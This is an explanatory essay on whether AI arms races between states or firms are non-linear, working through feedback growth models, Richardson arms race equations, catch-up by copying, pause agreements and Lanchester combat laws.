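# Whether AI arms race dynamics are non-linear in data and algorithms

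## What the claim says and what "non-linear" can mean

An arms race is a competition in which rivals build up military capability in response to each other. Britain and Germany raced to build battleships before the First World War, and the United States and the Soviet Union later did the same with nuclear weapons. Since the mid-2010s, politicians, military officers and journalists have spoken of a new arms race in artificial intelligence, mostly between the United States and China.

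AI depends heavily on data and algorithms, which a state can copy and improve without building anything. Many analysts conclude that small gains compound and that one side could pull away before the other had time to respond. In a naval race, a state that is two battleships behind can see the gap and order two more, because ships arrive one at a time. AI competition is usually called "non-linear" because of this difference, but the term covers several different ideas, and evidence for one is often not evidence for another.

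### What a state must build and what it can copy

In earlier arms races, as James Lewis of the think tank CEPA points out, anyone could see who was ahead by counting battleships, missiles or bombs, though the count didn't show how well each side would use them. Each weapon took steel, labour and time to build. The tenth ship cost roughly as much as the ninth, and ships began to deteriorate once they were launched.

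The ingredients of AI include training data, algorithms and compute. Training data are the examples from which a system learns, such as labelled photographs of tanks or hours of drone video. Algorithms are the methods, written as software, that a computer uses to extract patterns from those examples. (Writers on strategy often use "algorithm" to mean the trained model, which is a large file of numbers.) Compute is the chips and processing used to train a model and to run it afterwards.

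Data and algorithms are information, and copying information costs almost nothing. An air force that improves its target-recognition software can send the new version to every aircraft that runs it. Data also isn't used up when someone uses it, so the popular comparison of data with oil is misleading in this respect. *The U.S. Versus China . . . Versus the Rest?* (Weber, 2018) illustrates the difference with a self-driving car, whose tyres wear down with use while its software gets better. It adds that developers can update some data products daily.

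Software is also hard to count. Michael Horowitz (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, gives the example of the MQ-9 Reaper, an armed American drone that a pilot flies remotely. A version controlled by an algorithm would look the same from outside, because only the software would differ. Ferguson (2026), in *The Strategic Logic of the AI Arms Race*, thinks it is nearly impossible to verify treaties reliably, since a state can easily conceal or falsify software and training data.

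Much of military AI still has to be physically built, though, including the chips, data centres and drones. Ferguson puts Ukraine's output at 10,000 to 20,000 drones a day and expects Chinese manufacturers to make 8 to 15 million in 2026, while the Pentagon plans for 300,000 by 2027. Software updates can't close that gap. Daniels and Chang (2021), in *National Power After AI*, suggest that defence planners may come to count autonomous systems and domestic supplies of AI chips the way they once counted soldiers and potential recruits. Compute is easier to access from a distance than most manufactured goods, since users can rent chips over a network, but the chips wear out and need replacing.

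Algorithms and data that are easy to copy can still be hard to produce. Horowitz notes that training an advanced algorithm takes a great deal of hardware, while running it afterwards takes far less. Daniels and Chang stress that an organisation must structure, label and clean its data before most systems can learn from them. Some data are also scarce to begin with. Ferguson judges China severely short of military training data, largely because it has not fought a war since 1979. A rival may need to spy or fight a war to get data that their owner can easily copy.

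### Four meanings of "non-linear"

Weber used these properties to make an unusually clear early version of the claim. A firm with an excellent map application attracts users, whose data improve the algorithms, and the better product attracts still more users. He reasoned that the leader should "speed away from competitors at an ever-accelerating pace", and he thought the logic could apply to countries as well as firms. His argument contains at least two ideas, one about how capability grows and one about the distance between competitors. Other versions of the claim add two more.

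A relationship is linear when each unit of input adds the same amount as the one before. With *curved returns*, each extra unit adds more or less than the one before. Economists call the returns diminishing when each extra unit adds less. For example, the millionth photograph of a tank will probably improve a recognition system less than the hundredth did.

*Feedback* means that greater capability makes capability grow faster, as when an AI system writes code that its developers use to build the next one.

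*Thresholds* are points at which a small difference flips an outcome. For example, a ship can fire from safety if its missiles outrange the enemy's by even a kilometre.

*Divergence* means that the gap between rivals widens, so that a side one year ahead today is two years ahead later on.

The fear that a rival will pull away is a fear of divergence. Curved returns, feedback and thresholds are often cited as evidence of divergence, but none of them implies it.

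For example, suppose that capability equals the square root of the data a side holds, so that returns diminish. A leader with 100 units of data has a capability of 10, and a follower with 64 units has 8. If each gathers 300 more units, their capabilities rise to 20 and about 19.1, and the gap shrinks by more than half. With increasing returns, the gap would widen as long as both sides kept adding equal amounts, but a follower who gathered data faster or obtained the leader's data could still catch up.

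Feedback is the harder case because the answer depends on how one measures the gap. Suppose both sides grow by 10 per cent a year, with the leader starting at 120 and the follower at 100. After ten years they are at about 311 and 259. The difference has grown from 20 to 52, but the ratio is still 1.2, and the follower is still where the leader was about 23 months earlier. This calendar lag stays constant under feedback of any strength, provided that both sides follow the same rule and neither affects the other. If the rule is dC/dt = g(C), where C is capability and g(C) is how fast a side at that level improves, then a follower who starts τ years behind stays τ years behind, so F(t) = L(t − τ), where F and L are the follower's and leader's capabilities.

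The advantage those 23 months give the leader depends on how growth scales with capability. If growth is more than proportional to capability, the ratio between the two sides' capabilities rises, and the same lag gives the leader an increasing advantage. If it is less than proportional, the ratio shrinks. Any leak of methods from leader to follower also shortens the lag. Weber's conclusion therefore holds only if the loop is strong or runs faster for the leader than for anyone else, and if leaks stay small. He conceded part of this, writing that no such loop runs forever, but he wanted to hear why and when it would weaken before he stopped worrying.

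When a contest depends on a threshold, a constant gap between two sides can decide it at some stages of their progress and not at others. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the AI company OpenAI, describes operations with a "trap" structure, in which a move looks attractive until one examines it some minimum number of steps ahead. If the trap closes at the eighth step, a side that plans nine steps ahead can set it for a side that plans seven. The same two-step lead would not have helped earlier, when the sides planned six and four steps ahead, because neither could have seen the trap. It will not help later, when they plan eleven and nine steps ahead, because both will see it.

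Two competitors can diverge without any curve, feedback loop or threshold. If one navy launches six ships a year and another launches four, the gap between them grows by two ships a year.

### Where the claim came from

The most famous version of the claim includes no mechanism. On 1 September 2017, at the opening of the Russian school year, President Vladimir Putin told students that whoever leads in AI "will become the ruler of the world" (Meyer, 2017, *Vladimir Putin Says Whoever Leads in Artificial Intelligence Will Rule the World*). This is closest to a threshold claim, in which everything else follows from taking the lead. The Associated Press (2017) paraphrase is closer still, because it refers to whoever "reaches a breakthrough".

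Horowitz's 2018 article opens with Putin's sentence but reaches a much more guarded conclusion. He argued that AI is an enabling technology, more like the internal combustion engine or electricity than a weapon, and that its effect on the balance of power depends on how armed forces use it. As a warning, he cites the aircraft carrier. The Royal Navy invented it in 1918 but then valued it mainly as a platform for planes that spotted targets for battleships, while the American and Japanese navies saw that it could be a mobile airfield.

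He set out two possibilities for how long a lead might last. If the useful algorithms are close to commercial ones, they will spread quickly and the gap between militaries will narrow. If they come out of purely military research, or if only the richest states can afford to train them, early adopters will keep their advantage for longer. In his account, hardware often gives a more durable lead because rivals take longer to acquire it. This runs counter to the popular argument, since the ease of copying that lets a state upgrade its whole fleet also makes it easier for the upgrade to end up in another state's fleet.

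In a 2019 Democratic presidential debate, Andrew Yang said that the United States was potentially losing "the AI arms race to China", citing Beijing's access to vast amounts of data and its spending on research (Foreign Policy, 2019). This popular argument assumes that additional data keeps helping as it accumulates. Experiments can address whether the returns to data are non-linear.

Daniels and Chang gave the idea a more careful form in a 2021 study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). They write that before industrialisation, military power depended on how many soldiers a state could raise, and that afterwards it also depended on factories and resources. AI adds data, skilled researchers, compute, and organisations able to use them. They describe a feedback loop in which Chinese surveillance systems gather data, the data help Chinese firms build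 better systems, and those systems gather more data. But that loop concerns control of a population, and how it affects combat is unclear. They also caution that "revolution" does not imply speed, since industrialisation took decades and was revolutionary because the eventual change was so large.

In 2026, CSIS's *AI and Grand Strategy* called a coming AI arms race conventional wisdom and placed Putin's remark beside similar language in the current US National Security Strategy. Pruet and colleagues, writing in the same year, treat the underlying question as open. They contrast a world in which capability improves gradually as resources grow with one in which it jumps, and they connect fears that a small lead could prove decisive to the second. Governments' beliefs about which world they live in matter even before anyone knows the answer. A state that expects gradual improvement loses more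 by attacking its rival's AI programme than by tolerating it, while a state that expects a jump has a motive to strike early.

### Whether to call it an arms race

Some specialists reject the label. Paul Scharre, who had led the team behind the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, wrote in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021), "There is no AI arms race." He relied on Michael Wallace's 1979 definition, in which two or more nations raise military spending at abnormal rates at the same time, because of each other rather than for domestic reasons. Wallace took growth of 4 to 5 per cent a year, after inflation, as normal. In an arms race, spending grows by more than 10 per cent a year, and sometimes by 20 or 25.

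Scharre accepted that the United States and China were comparable and closely entangled rivals, but he argued that spending failed the test for an arms race. Bloomberg Government had found that AI research and development made up about $5 billion of the Pentagon's 2020 budget, or roughly 0.7 per cent. He admitted that such estimates were crude, since AI systems can't be counted the way ships can. This weakens the test more than he allows, because a measure designed for things that states build may miss a build-up in things they copy.

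The American figures have also changed. In April 2026 the Pentagon asked Congress for $1.5 trillion for fiscal 2027, including $53.6 billion for autonomy, drone platforms and logistics (DefenseScoop, 2026). DroneXL (2026), citing Bloomberg, put the total 42 per cent above the current year's budget, far beyond Wallace's line. But $350 billion of the request depends on reconciliation, a special procedure for budget bills. Without that money, the increase would be about 9 per cent before inflation, which is below the line. Most of the drone money also depends on reconciliation, as Breaking Defense (2026) noted.

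The request would raise funding for the Pentagon's autonomous warfare group from $225.9 million to nearly $54 billion, but an official told Task & Purpose that the new sum consolidates all unmanned efforts, including procurement and maintenance. Some of the increase is therefore probably a change in accounting, and much of the money would buy machines. One country's request is also weak evidence of whether its rival is spending at the same pace, or whether rivalry is causing the increase.

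Lewis objects instead that AI is a software tool and that the competition to build it is mainly between private companies seeking revenue. Unlike both critics, Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang regard arms race dynamics in military AI as already observable (*Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, 2026).

Much of this disagreement is about the term "arms race". Scharre thinks the competition is dangerous but prefers to call it a security dilemma, which Robert Jervis defined in 1978 as a situation in which many of the steps a state takes to protect itself leave others less secure. A security dilemma requires no particular rate of spending. Scharre's main example is speed. If one side hands battlefield decisions to machines that decide faster, even if they decide worse, the other side comes under pressure to do the same. In a later interview with 80,000 Hours, he was willing to call this an "arms race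 in speed". It fits the looser definition of an arms race, in which rivals build up in response to each other, a process Lewis Fry Richardson modeled mathematically in the last century. In Scharre's account, both sides may automate and lose some control over the fighting without either gaining on the other.

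## Mathematical models of rivals who respond to each other

The best-known mathematical model of an arms race describes the kind of competition that worries Scharre, in which each side builds because the other does. Lewis Fry Richardson, an English meteorologist and pacifist who pioneered weather forecasting by calculation, applied similar methods to the causes of war. He gave each of two countries one equation:

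dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

Here x and y are the two countries' armaments, or their spending on them, and dx/dt and dy/dt are the rates at which these change. The term ky represents the threat from the second country. The more weapons it has, the faster the first country builds, and k measures how strongly the first country reacts. The term −ax represents the burden of a large arsenal, which costs money to maintain and so discourages further building. The constant g represents standing hostility, which makes the first country arm even if neither country has weapons. A negative g would represent goodwill. The corresponding constants for the second country are l, b and h.

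### When Richardson's race runs away

Suppose the second country's arsenal stays fixed at y. The first country stops building when ky − ax + g = 0, which means x = (ky + g)/a. Each extra unit of y therefore adds k/a units to x, and each extra unit of x likewise adds l/b units to y. After a full round of reactions, an extra weapon on one side leads that side to add kl/ab more. The race settles down if kl/ab is below one, because each round is smaller than the last, and grows without limit if it is above one, because each round is larger.

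The race is therefore stable when ab exceeds kl. The formal derivation gives the same condition, because solutions grow or shrink at rates λ that satisfy λ² + (a + b)λ + (ab − kl) = 0, and both rates are negative exactly when ab > kl. The arsenals then settle at x = (bg + kh)/(ab − kl) and y = (ah + lg)/(ab − kl). *Stability analysis of Richardson models with delay for confrontation between two countries* (Faria and Martynyuk, 2026) interprets ab as economic self-restraint and kl as mutual fear.

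These equations are linear, so the hundredth enemy missile provokes as much building as the first, with no increasing or diminishing returns. They still produce exponential growth whenever kl exceeds ab. Exponential growth in an arms race is therefore not evidence of any non-linearity beyond the feedback through the rival's reaction.

Arsenals can also grow without limit without either side pulling ahead. Suppose two countries have a = b = 0.2 and k = l = 0.3 per year, no standing hostility, and arsenals of 120 and 100. The total grows by about 10 per cent a year, because k is larger than a by 0.1. But the difference between them shrinks at a rate of a + k, or 0.5 a year, because the side with fewer weapons faces the bigger threat and carries the smaller burden. After ten years each country has about 299 units, and the gap has shrunk from 20 to about 0.1. If the countries have different coefficients,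 the ratio between their arsenals settles at a constant.

It is less clear how well the model fits real arms races. Richardson tried it on military spending before the First World War. According to PRIO's *Lewis F Richardson*, Ron Smith finds some statistical evidence that such models describe spending by pairs such as India and Pakistan. This support is modest, and spending may be a poor guide to a build-up in software.

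### Delays and hostility that grows with the arsenals

Richardson's countries react instantly, while real ones need time to gather intelligence, debate a budget and build factories. Faria and Martynyuk add a delay τ, so that what each country builds today depends on how large both arsenals were a time τ ago. The condition ab > kl is then no longer enough. The balance holds only if the delay is shorter than

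τ₋ = π[(a + b) − √((a + b)² − 4(ab − kl))] / [4(ab − kl)]

In Faria and Martynyuk's worked example, a = 2, b = 1, k = 3 and l = 1/4, which gives a critical delay of π/5, or about 0.63. That is about seven and a half months if time is measured in years. Hill had earlier put the threshold three times higher, at about 23 months in this example, but Faria and Martynyuk show that this was wrong.

When the delay exceeds the critical value, the arsenals overshoot. Each country keeps building against a threat that has already peaked, then keeps cutting after the threat has returned, and the swings get wider. In the formula, doubling all four coefficients halves the critical delay. So if software lets rivals build up twice as fast once they decide to, while intelligence and budgets take as long as before, a previously stable balance could start to swing.

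This result depends, however, on Faria and Martynyuk's choice to delay each country's reaction to its own arsenal as well as to its rival's. If each country reacted immediately to the cost of its own arsenal and late only to its rival's weapons, the balance would stay stable for any length of delay whenever ab > kl, because each round of reactions would still be smaller than the one before.

Faria and Martynyuk also let hostility change with the arsenals, which makes the model non-linear. If hostility levels off as arsenals grow, because people tire of it, the swings settle into a lasting cycle of build-up, exhaustion, détente and renewed fear. If hostility rises by more with each added missile, no stable cycle forms, and a small shock near the critical delay can set off an escalation. The mathematics covers only what happens close to the balance point, and they don't test it on any actual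 arms race. In this model, non-linearity affects how the race becomes unstable but doesn't determine who leads.

Other models in this family have thresholds. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) credits Intriligator and Brito (1984) with asking when a build-up pushes two rivals across a threshold instead of towards a stable balance. Its own model of attackers racing defenders also has a threshold, with containment on one side and runaway on the other. Two races that start close together but on opposite sides of the threshold can end very differently.

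### Rivals whose progress compounds

In Richardson's model, a country with no rival and no hostility lets its arsenal shrink. AI capability may behave differently, because feedback can keep it growing even if nobody feels threatened. A simple model of this is dA/dt = A^p, where A is capability and p sets the strength of the feedback. When p = 1, the growth rate is proportional to capability, so growth is exponential. Growth is slower than exponential when p is below 1 and faster when p is above 1.

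Suppose the leader starts at A = 1 and the follower is half a year behind on the same path. The leader's capability after t years is (1 + t/2)² if p = 0.5, e^t if p = 1, and 1/(1 − t/2)² if p = 1.5. The ratio of the leader's capability to the follower's changes as follows.

| Feedback | 0.5 years | 1.5 years | 1.9 years | 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p = 0.5 | 1.56 | 1.36 | 1.32 | 1.16 |
| p = 1 | 1.65 | 1.65 | 1.65 | 1.65 |
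| p = 1.5 | 1.78 | 4 | 36 | no value |

The last cell is empty because, with p = 1.5, the leader's capability becomes infinite after two years. No real quantity becomes infinite, so the equation can at best describe growth until some resource runs short.

The calendar lag is six months in every cell, but the resulting capability gap varies. Whether the gap grows or shrinks can depend on how it is measured. With p = 0.5, the ratio of capabilities falls from 1.56 to 1.16, while the difference triples from 0.56 to 1.69.

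A gap that widens on one scale can stay constant on another. When p = 1.5, an evaluator could score capability as 2(1 − 1/√A), which ranks systems in the same order as A does. On that score, the leader gains one point a year and stays half a point ahead while the ratio climbs to 36. Only the calendar lag is the same on every scale. A large ratio matters if A has practical effects, such as on who wins battles, but the growth equation doesn't show whether it does.

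### Whether any gap can only grow

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) describes, without endorsing it, a school of thought called the dominance doctrine. Adherents expect the first actor with sufficiently advanced AI to gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to impose its will on everyone else. They argue in part that once AI systems do most of the work of AI research, progress would compound exponentially, and any gap between the leader and others "could only grow over time", at an increasing rate.

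The claim as stated is true of the difference in capability but false of the ratio and the calendar lag, which both stay constant under exponential growth. The ratio keeps growing only if p is above 1, and only measurement can show whether this holds for AI research. As long as both sides follow the same rule, the lag doesn't grow, whatever the value of p.

A leader that automates research first pulls further ahead only until the follower automates too. Suppose that capability doubles every year before automation and grows tenfold every year after it, and that the follower is six months behind. Before automation, the ratio of the leader's capability to the follower's is about 1.4. It rises to about 3.2 during the six months in which only the leader has automated, then stops rising because both are growing at the same rate.

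The statements that Amadori and colleagues quote in support of the doctrine make different claims, and some hold up better than others under this test. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who wrote the essay series *Situational Awareness*, thought it plausible that a lead of mere months could be decisive if progress became explosive. His claim requires only a constant lag and a steep curve, as in the bottom row of the table. The AI company Anthropic went further in a pitch deck, predicting that companies with the best models of 2025 or 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up". That prediction requires the lag to grow or something to stop the followers. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a critic of the race narrative whom Amadori and colleagues also quote, lists the leader's ability to hold or extend its lead separately from the assumption that AI speeds up AI research, and the equations support treating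 the two as separate assumptions.

A follower's lag can grow if the leader follows a faster rule, for example because the leader owns more chips. If both grow exponentially but the follower's growth rate is 80 per cent of the leader's, the lag lengthens by about 2.4 months every year. The two diverge because their rates are unequal, as two navies would if they launched ships at different rates.

### A follower that can copy

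So far neither side has learned anything from the other. The economist Li Gan adds this in *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), a study of how long a pause in AI development could last. Gan's leader has capability F and the follower has capability F_B, on a scale where 0 means that AI can automate machine-learning engineering and 1 means that it surpasses human scientists in every field. The follower advances according to

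dF_B/dt = a_B · e^(γ_B·t) · φ(F_B)/φ(0) + δ · max(F − F_B, 0)

The expression before the plus sign describes the follower's own research. The constant a_B is its starting speed. The factor e^(γ_B·t) represents the growth of its research capacity as it installs more chips. In Gan's scenario, compute quadruples each year, which doubles research capacity. The ratio φ(F_B)/φ(0) represents the feedback from AI that helps with research, which makes research ten times faster at the top of the scale than at the bottom.

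The term after the plus sign is diffusion, the spread of knowledge from leader to follower. Each month the follower closes a fraction δ of the remaining gap. If the follower overtakes the leader, diffusion stops, because in this model it has nothing left to copy.

Diffusion limits the gap between leader and follower. Suppose the leader advances by 5 points a month, the follower's own research yields 1 point a month, and diffusion closes 10 per cent of the gap each month. The gap then moves towards (5 − 1)/0.1, or 40 points, so a gap of 20 points widens and a gap of 60 points narrows. If the leader speeds up to 9 points a month, the gap settles at 80 points instead. Because a wider gap gives the follower more to copy, the gap can keep growing only if the leader's research keeps speeding up relative to the follower's.

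In Gan's numerical version of the model, the follower starts six months behind and would need 12 months to catch a leader that halted completely. Catching up takes longer than six months because diffusion fades as the gap closes, so the follower has to cover the last stretch mostly through its own slower research. With constant speeds, the time to catch a halted leader is ln(1 + δG/a)/δ, where G is the gap at the halt and a is the speed of the follower's own research. For a six-month lag to take 12 months to close, the follower must close 10.6 per cent of the gap each month, and 81 per cent of its initial progress must come from diffusion.

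Gan calculated the 81 per cent from the lag and the catch-up time in the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of policy proposals from August 2026 that its subtitle calls "tentative". Nobody measured the figure, so it would be a mistake to quote it as a finding about the world. Small changes to the two judgements behind it change the result a lot. In the version with constant speeds, a lag of four months would imply that 94 per cent of the follower's progress came from diffusion, and a lag of eight months would imply 58 per cent. Gan says that the numbers describe a scenario and are not estimates of what countries can do.

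The scenario also implies a very weak follower. Its own research proceeds at about 13 per cent of the leader's pace at the same capability and date, as it would if it had 1.7 per cent of the leader's compute. Gan therefore models a stronger follower, with as much compute as the leader and no diffusion. If this follower were also six months behind and the leader halted, it would catch up in 4.4 months.

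That is faster than the leader originally made the same progress, because chips have accumulated in the meantime. The rule that calendar lags stay constant holds only if growth depends on capability alone. In Gan's equations, growth also depends on the date, so a follower reaches each level of capability with more compute than the leader had at that level. If two sides with equal compute both kept racing, a six-month lag would shrink to about 2.7 months within a year, despite strong feedback throughout and without any copying.

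### Why a pause gets harder to hold

The same growth in compute complicates agreements to stop capability research. If both countries stop but keep installing chips, the gap between their AIs stays the same. But the longer the follower waits before secretly resuming work, the more compute it has and the less time it needs to reach the leader's level.

In Gan's scenario, a follower that cheats on the first day of the pause needs 12 months to catch up. After a year of compliance it needs 8.6 months, and after two years 5.74. The leader has to detect the cheating and restart its own programme within that window, so an inspection system that takes ten months to notice a breach would be too slow after a year of compliance. For the follower with equal compute, the window shrinks from 4.4 months to 1.2 over the same two years. A government that sees its window shrinking may also be tempted to act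 before it closes.

Gan uses this window to estimate how long an agreement would remain worth keeping. A shorter window requires more intensive monitoring, which eventually costs more than a country gains from the pause. With Gan's chosen inputs, this happens after 18.9 months. If compute doubles every three months instead of six, it happens after 10.9 months, while halving the cost of monitoring extends the agreement to 31.8 months. These figures are less precise than they look because they depend on the values the model gives to national survival and strategic control, and Gan writes that no evidence guides those values.

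The follower may also gain little by overtaking the leader. If the follower cheats from the start of a three-year pause and the leader does nothing until the pause ends, the follower overtakes it. But the leader still reaches the top of the scale first, less than four months after restarting, because the follower has run out of things to copy and its own research is slow. Overtaking is decisive only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself, as Gan assumes it is, for instance because the follower can use it for an attack.

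### Laggards who give up, leap ahead or race in secret

The follower in Gan's model works at full speed regardless of how far behind it is. Economists who study innovation races instead model firms that watch each other's progress and respond to it. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, trace this work to a 1983 article by Fudenberg, Gilbert, Stiglitz and Tirole and to two articles by Harris and Vickers from 1985 and 1987. In these models, a firm that is behind may become discouraged, or it may leapfrog the leader.

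When two firms race for a single patent and can see each other's position, the follower may become discouraged. If it knows that the leader can match any burst of effort, it expects to pay for research and lose anyway. It may therefore quit while the gap is still small, after which the leader can relax. This threshold effect in behaviour can decide the race even when the technology improves at a steady rate. To leapfrog the leader, the follower needs an opening such as a discovery that makes the leader's accumulated work irrelevant, or progress that the leader notices too late.

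Richardson's equations predict the opposite for laggards, because the country with fewer weapons builds faster. Much of the disagreement depends on whether second place is worth anything. The loser of a patent race gets nothing for its research, so quitting early saves money. But a state with the second-best air force can still deter an invasion, and quitting would leave it weaker against the same hostile neighbour. Military AI looks closer to Richardson's case in this respect, unless governments come to believe that the first to reach some level of AI takes everything.

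*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that each decide whether to race towards superintelligence (AI that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all economically relevant domains) or to pause. Racing carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe for everyone. When the two are nearly level, and neither weighs catastrophe too heavily, both race. When one is well ahead, it may prefer to pause, since it will probably win anyway and has more to fear from an accident than from its rival. The state behind may see a chance to overtake and keep racing. In that case, a wide gap leads the two states to act in ways that would narrow it. The model can't show how far the gap would narrow, because it treats the gap as given and each state decides only once.

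All this assumes that rivals can see each other. Fudenberg and Koh drop that assumption in a model of two AI developers who each choose a speed between 0 and 1. Safety research advances at a constant speed g below 1. If the more capable developer gets ahead of safety research, both developers face a growing risk of a disaster that would end their profits for good. They can sometimes restrain each other by moving at speed g and threatening to race if the other goes faster.

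Now suppose a new model stays inside the company for a time L before anyone else learns of it. A developer that abandons mutual restraint moves at speed 1 during that time while its rival continues at speed g, which gives it a lead of L(1 − g). With a delay of six months and g = 0.5, the lead equals three months of full-speed work. Once the rival finds out, it can also move at full speed, but no faster, so it never catches up. Longer delays therefore make cheating more attractive. At intermediate levels of risk, mutual restraint lasts only if the delay is below a certain limit, while at high levels it can last with any delay.

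Fudenberg and Koh have profit-seeking firms in mind, though they think the results might also apply to the United States and China. In their model, secrecy alone is enough to make rivals diverge, even though capability never feeds back into the speed of research. The hidden lead grows linearly with the length of the delay. The model also rules out copying, so it can't be used to estimate how long the lead would last. At the rate of diffusion in Gan's scenario, a rival whose own research was equally fast would recover half of the lead within about six and a half months of discovering it.

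## Combat models: when a small technical edge decides a fight

A six-month lead in AI matters on a battlefield only if better software lets a force destroy more of the enemy or lose less of its own strength. Military analysts often estimate this effect with equations that Frederick Lanchester, a British engineer, devised for air combat during the First World War. In his best-known result, a small edge can decide which side survives when the two are evenly matched. But the result also gives the quality of each weapon less weight than the number of weapons, which is a problem for the view that better algorithms can make up for having fewer weapons.

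### Lanchester's square law

Suppose that R red units fight G green units, and that every unit can fire at the enemy throughout. MacKay (2005), in *Lanchester combat models*, writes the losses as

dR/dt = −gG

dG/dt = −rR

Here g is the number of red units that one green unit destroys per day, and r is the number of green units that one red unit destroys. These are the two sides' effectiveness. Dividing the first equation by the second gives rR dR = gG dG, and integrating both sides gives

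rR² − gG² = constant

If the constant is positive at the start, it stays positive, so only green can fall to zero. A side's fighting strength is therefore its effectiveness times the square of its numbers. Numbers are squared because a larger force both fires more shots and spreads the enemy's fire over more targets.

Two equally effective forces of 100 units destroy each other completely. If one is 10 per cent more effective, it has 100 × √(1 − 1/1.1), or about 30, units left when the other has none. A 20 per cent edge leaves about 41, and even a 1 per cent edge leaves about 10. The number of surviving units rises steeply near parity and then more slowly, since the first 10 points of advantage save about 30 units and the next 10 save only about 11 more.

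Yet doubling each unit's effectiveness strengthens a force only as much as multiplying its numbers by √2. An air force that doubles the killing power of 100 aircraft with new targeting software gains about as much as it would by buying 41 more of the old ones. In MacKay's example, green units are three times as effective but red has twice as many, and red wins because its numerical advantage is squared, giving it a factor of four against green's three.

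Green can reverse that result if it catches the red force split into two halves and fights them one after the other. It then wins with about 58 per cent of its units left. In general, splitting an enemy into N equal parts and fighting them in turn divides its strength by N. Software that finds isolated enemy units and directs a whole force against them could therefore give a large advantage, even if no individual weapon improves.

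### How well the law fits real battles

The square law assumes a continuous battle in which all units on a side are alike, everyone can aim at a visible enemy, and nobody retreats or receives reinforcements. If guns instead fire blindly into an area, a larger force also gives stray shells more targets to hit. Strength is then effectiveness times numbers, not numbers squared. Under this linear law, doubling effectiveness helps as much as doubling the force, but if two forces of 100 fight and one is 10 per cent more effective, it wins with only 9 survivors.

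MacKay also describes a case in which a small, technologically superior force may escape the square law. At first, the small force finds targets everywhere, while the larger force has few to find. The larger force's kills then depend on how many enemy units it can find, regardless of how many of its own units are searching. Suppose 100 green units face 1,000 red ones, and each green unit is 50 times as effective as a red one. Under the square law, red wins with about 707 units left. Under MacKay's equations for this case, red is down to about 82 units by the time green has lost half its force. Green would win even if the square law applied from that point on.

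Historical tests don't settle which law to use. In 1954, J. H. Engel published what he called a verification of Lanchester's law, using the battle of Iwo Jima. But Fricker's *Attrition Models of the Ardennes Campaign* (1998) found that neither the linear nor the square law fits that campaign. Tom Lucas and Turker Turkes, in *Fitting Lanchester Equations to the Battles of Kursk and Ardennes* (2004), found that many versions of the equations fit about equally well and that none of the basic laws fits particularly well.

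The evidence is also thin. *The effect of battle circumstances on fitting Lanchester equations* (2004) attributes the lack of consensus to a shortage of detailed battle data, and many of the studies listed in the Dupuy Institute's *Lanchester equations have been weighed* (2016) analyze the same two battles, the Ardennes and Kursk. MacKay finds the poor fit unsurprising because good records, where they exist, probably describe a series of small engagements rather than the single mêlée in the equations.

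Some analysts use battle data to estimate the power to which numbers are raised. MacKay reports that Hartley's analysis of a range of battles suggests exponents that imply a power of 0.7 in the general version of the equations. How much an edge helps depends heavily on this power.

| | Square law | Linear law | Hartley's fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power of numbers | 2 | 1 | 0.7 |
| Survivors out of 100 with a 10 per cent edge | 30 | 9 | 3 |
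| Survivors out of 100 with a 20 per cent edge | 41 | 17 | 8 |
| Extra units worth as much as doubled effectiveness | 41% | 100% | 169% |

The two halves of the popular argument therefore conflict, because small edges produce lopsided victories only when quality is a poor substitute for numbers, as under the square law. MacKay warns that the best-fitting powers vary so much between battles that the general model is of little use for predicting any particular battle.

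All these versions are also deterministic, so the stronger side always wins. *The Wiener Path Integral Interpretation of the 3:1 Combat Rule* (2025) lists weather, errors of judgement, equipment failures and luck among the reasons that simulated battles diverge from recorded ones. When chance is included, a side's probability of winning rises gradually with its edge instead of jumping at parity. Suppose these factors shift the ratio of effectiveness by a random amount, typically about 20 per cent in either direction (a bell curve on a logarithmic scale). With equal numbers, a side then wins about 52 per cent of the time with a 1 per cent edge, 68 per cent with a 10 per cent edge and 82 per cent with a 20 per cent edge.

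### Operations in which every step must work

Small gains can matter more when an operation has many steps. To strike a moving launcher, a force has to detect it, identify it, track it, pass on its position, choose a weapon, hit it and confirm the result. An intrusion into a computer network may take even more steps. If each of n steps succeeds with probability p and any failure ruins the operation, the operation succeeds with probability pⁿ.

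In a 20-step operation, raising reliability from 90 to 95 per cent per step raises overall success from 12 to 36 per cent. Going from 80 to 85 per cent adds less than three points, because the operation still nearly always fails. Returns to reliability therefore increase, at least until reliability approaches 100 per cent. But going from 90 to 95 per cent means halving the failure rate per step, and the extra data needed for that may be expensive.

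The calculation depends heavily on the assumption that a team cannot retry a failed step. If it can retry each failed step once, 90 per cent reliability per step gives an 82 per cent chance of overall success, and 95 per cent reliability gives 95 per cent. The better software then raises the chance of success by 13 percentage points instead of tripling it.

If the software improves only ten of the 20 steps, because the others depend on fuel, radio links or a general's approval, the operation's chance of success rises from 12 to 21 per cent, instead of to 36 per cent. An opponent can also attack the most vulnerable step. If a decoy cuts that step's chance of success from 95 to 50 per cent, the improved operation's chance falls from 36 to 19 per cent, which undoes most of the gain from better software at all 20 steps.

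### When both sides invest more

Progress can change which side benefits even if neither gains an edge. *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) examines how an attacker's prospects change when both sides put more into a conflict. In two simple models, growth favours the attacker at first and the defender later.

Their first model is of a ground invasion. The defender doesn't know where the attack will come, so it spreads its forces evenly along the front, while the attacker concentrates. Suppose there are ten possible points of attack, at most 100 of the attacker's tanks can usefully fight at each, and the attacker loses two tanks for every one it destroys. If each side has 100 tanks, the attacker sends all of them against a point defended by ten, and 80 break through. With 200 tanks each, the attacker strikes two points and 120 break through. With 400 each,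 only 80 do. With 500 each, none do, because the defender has 50 tanks at every point, enough to destroy the 100 that the attacker can use there.

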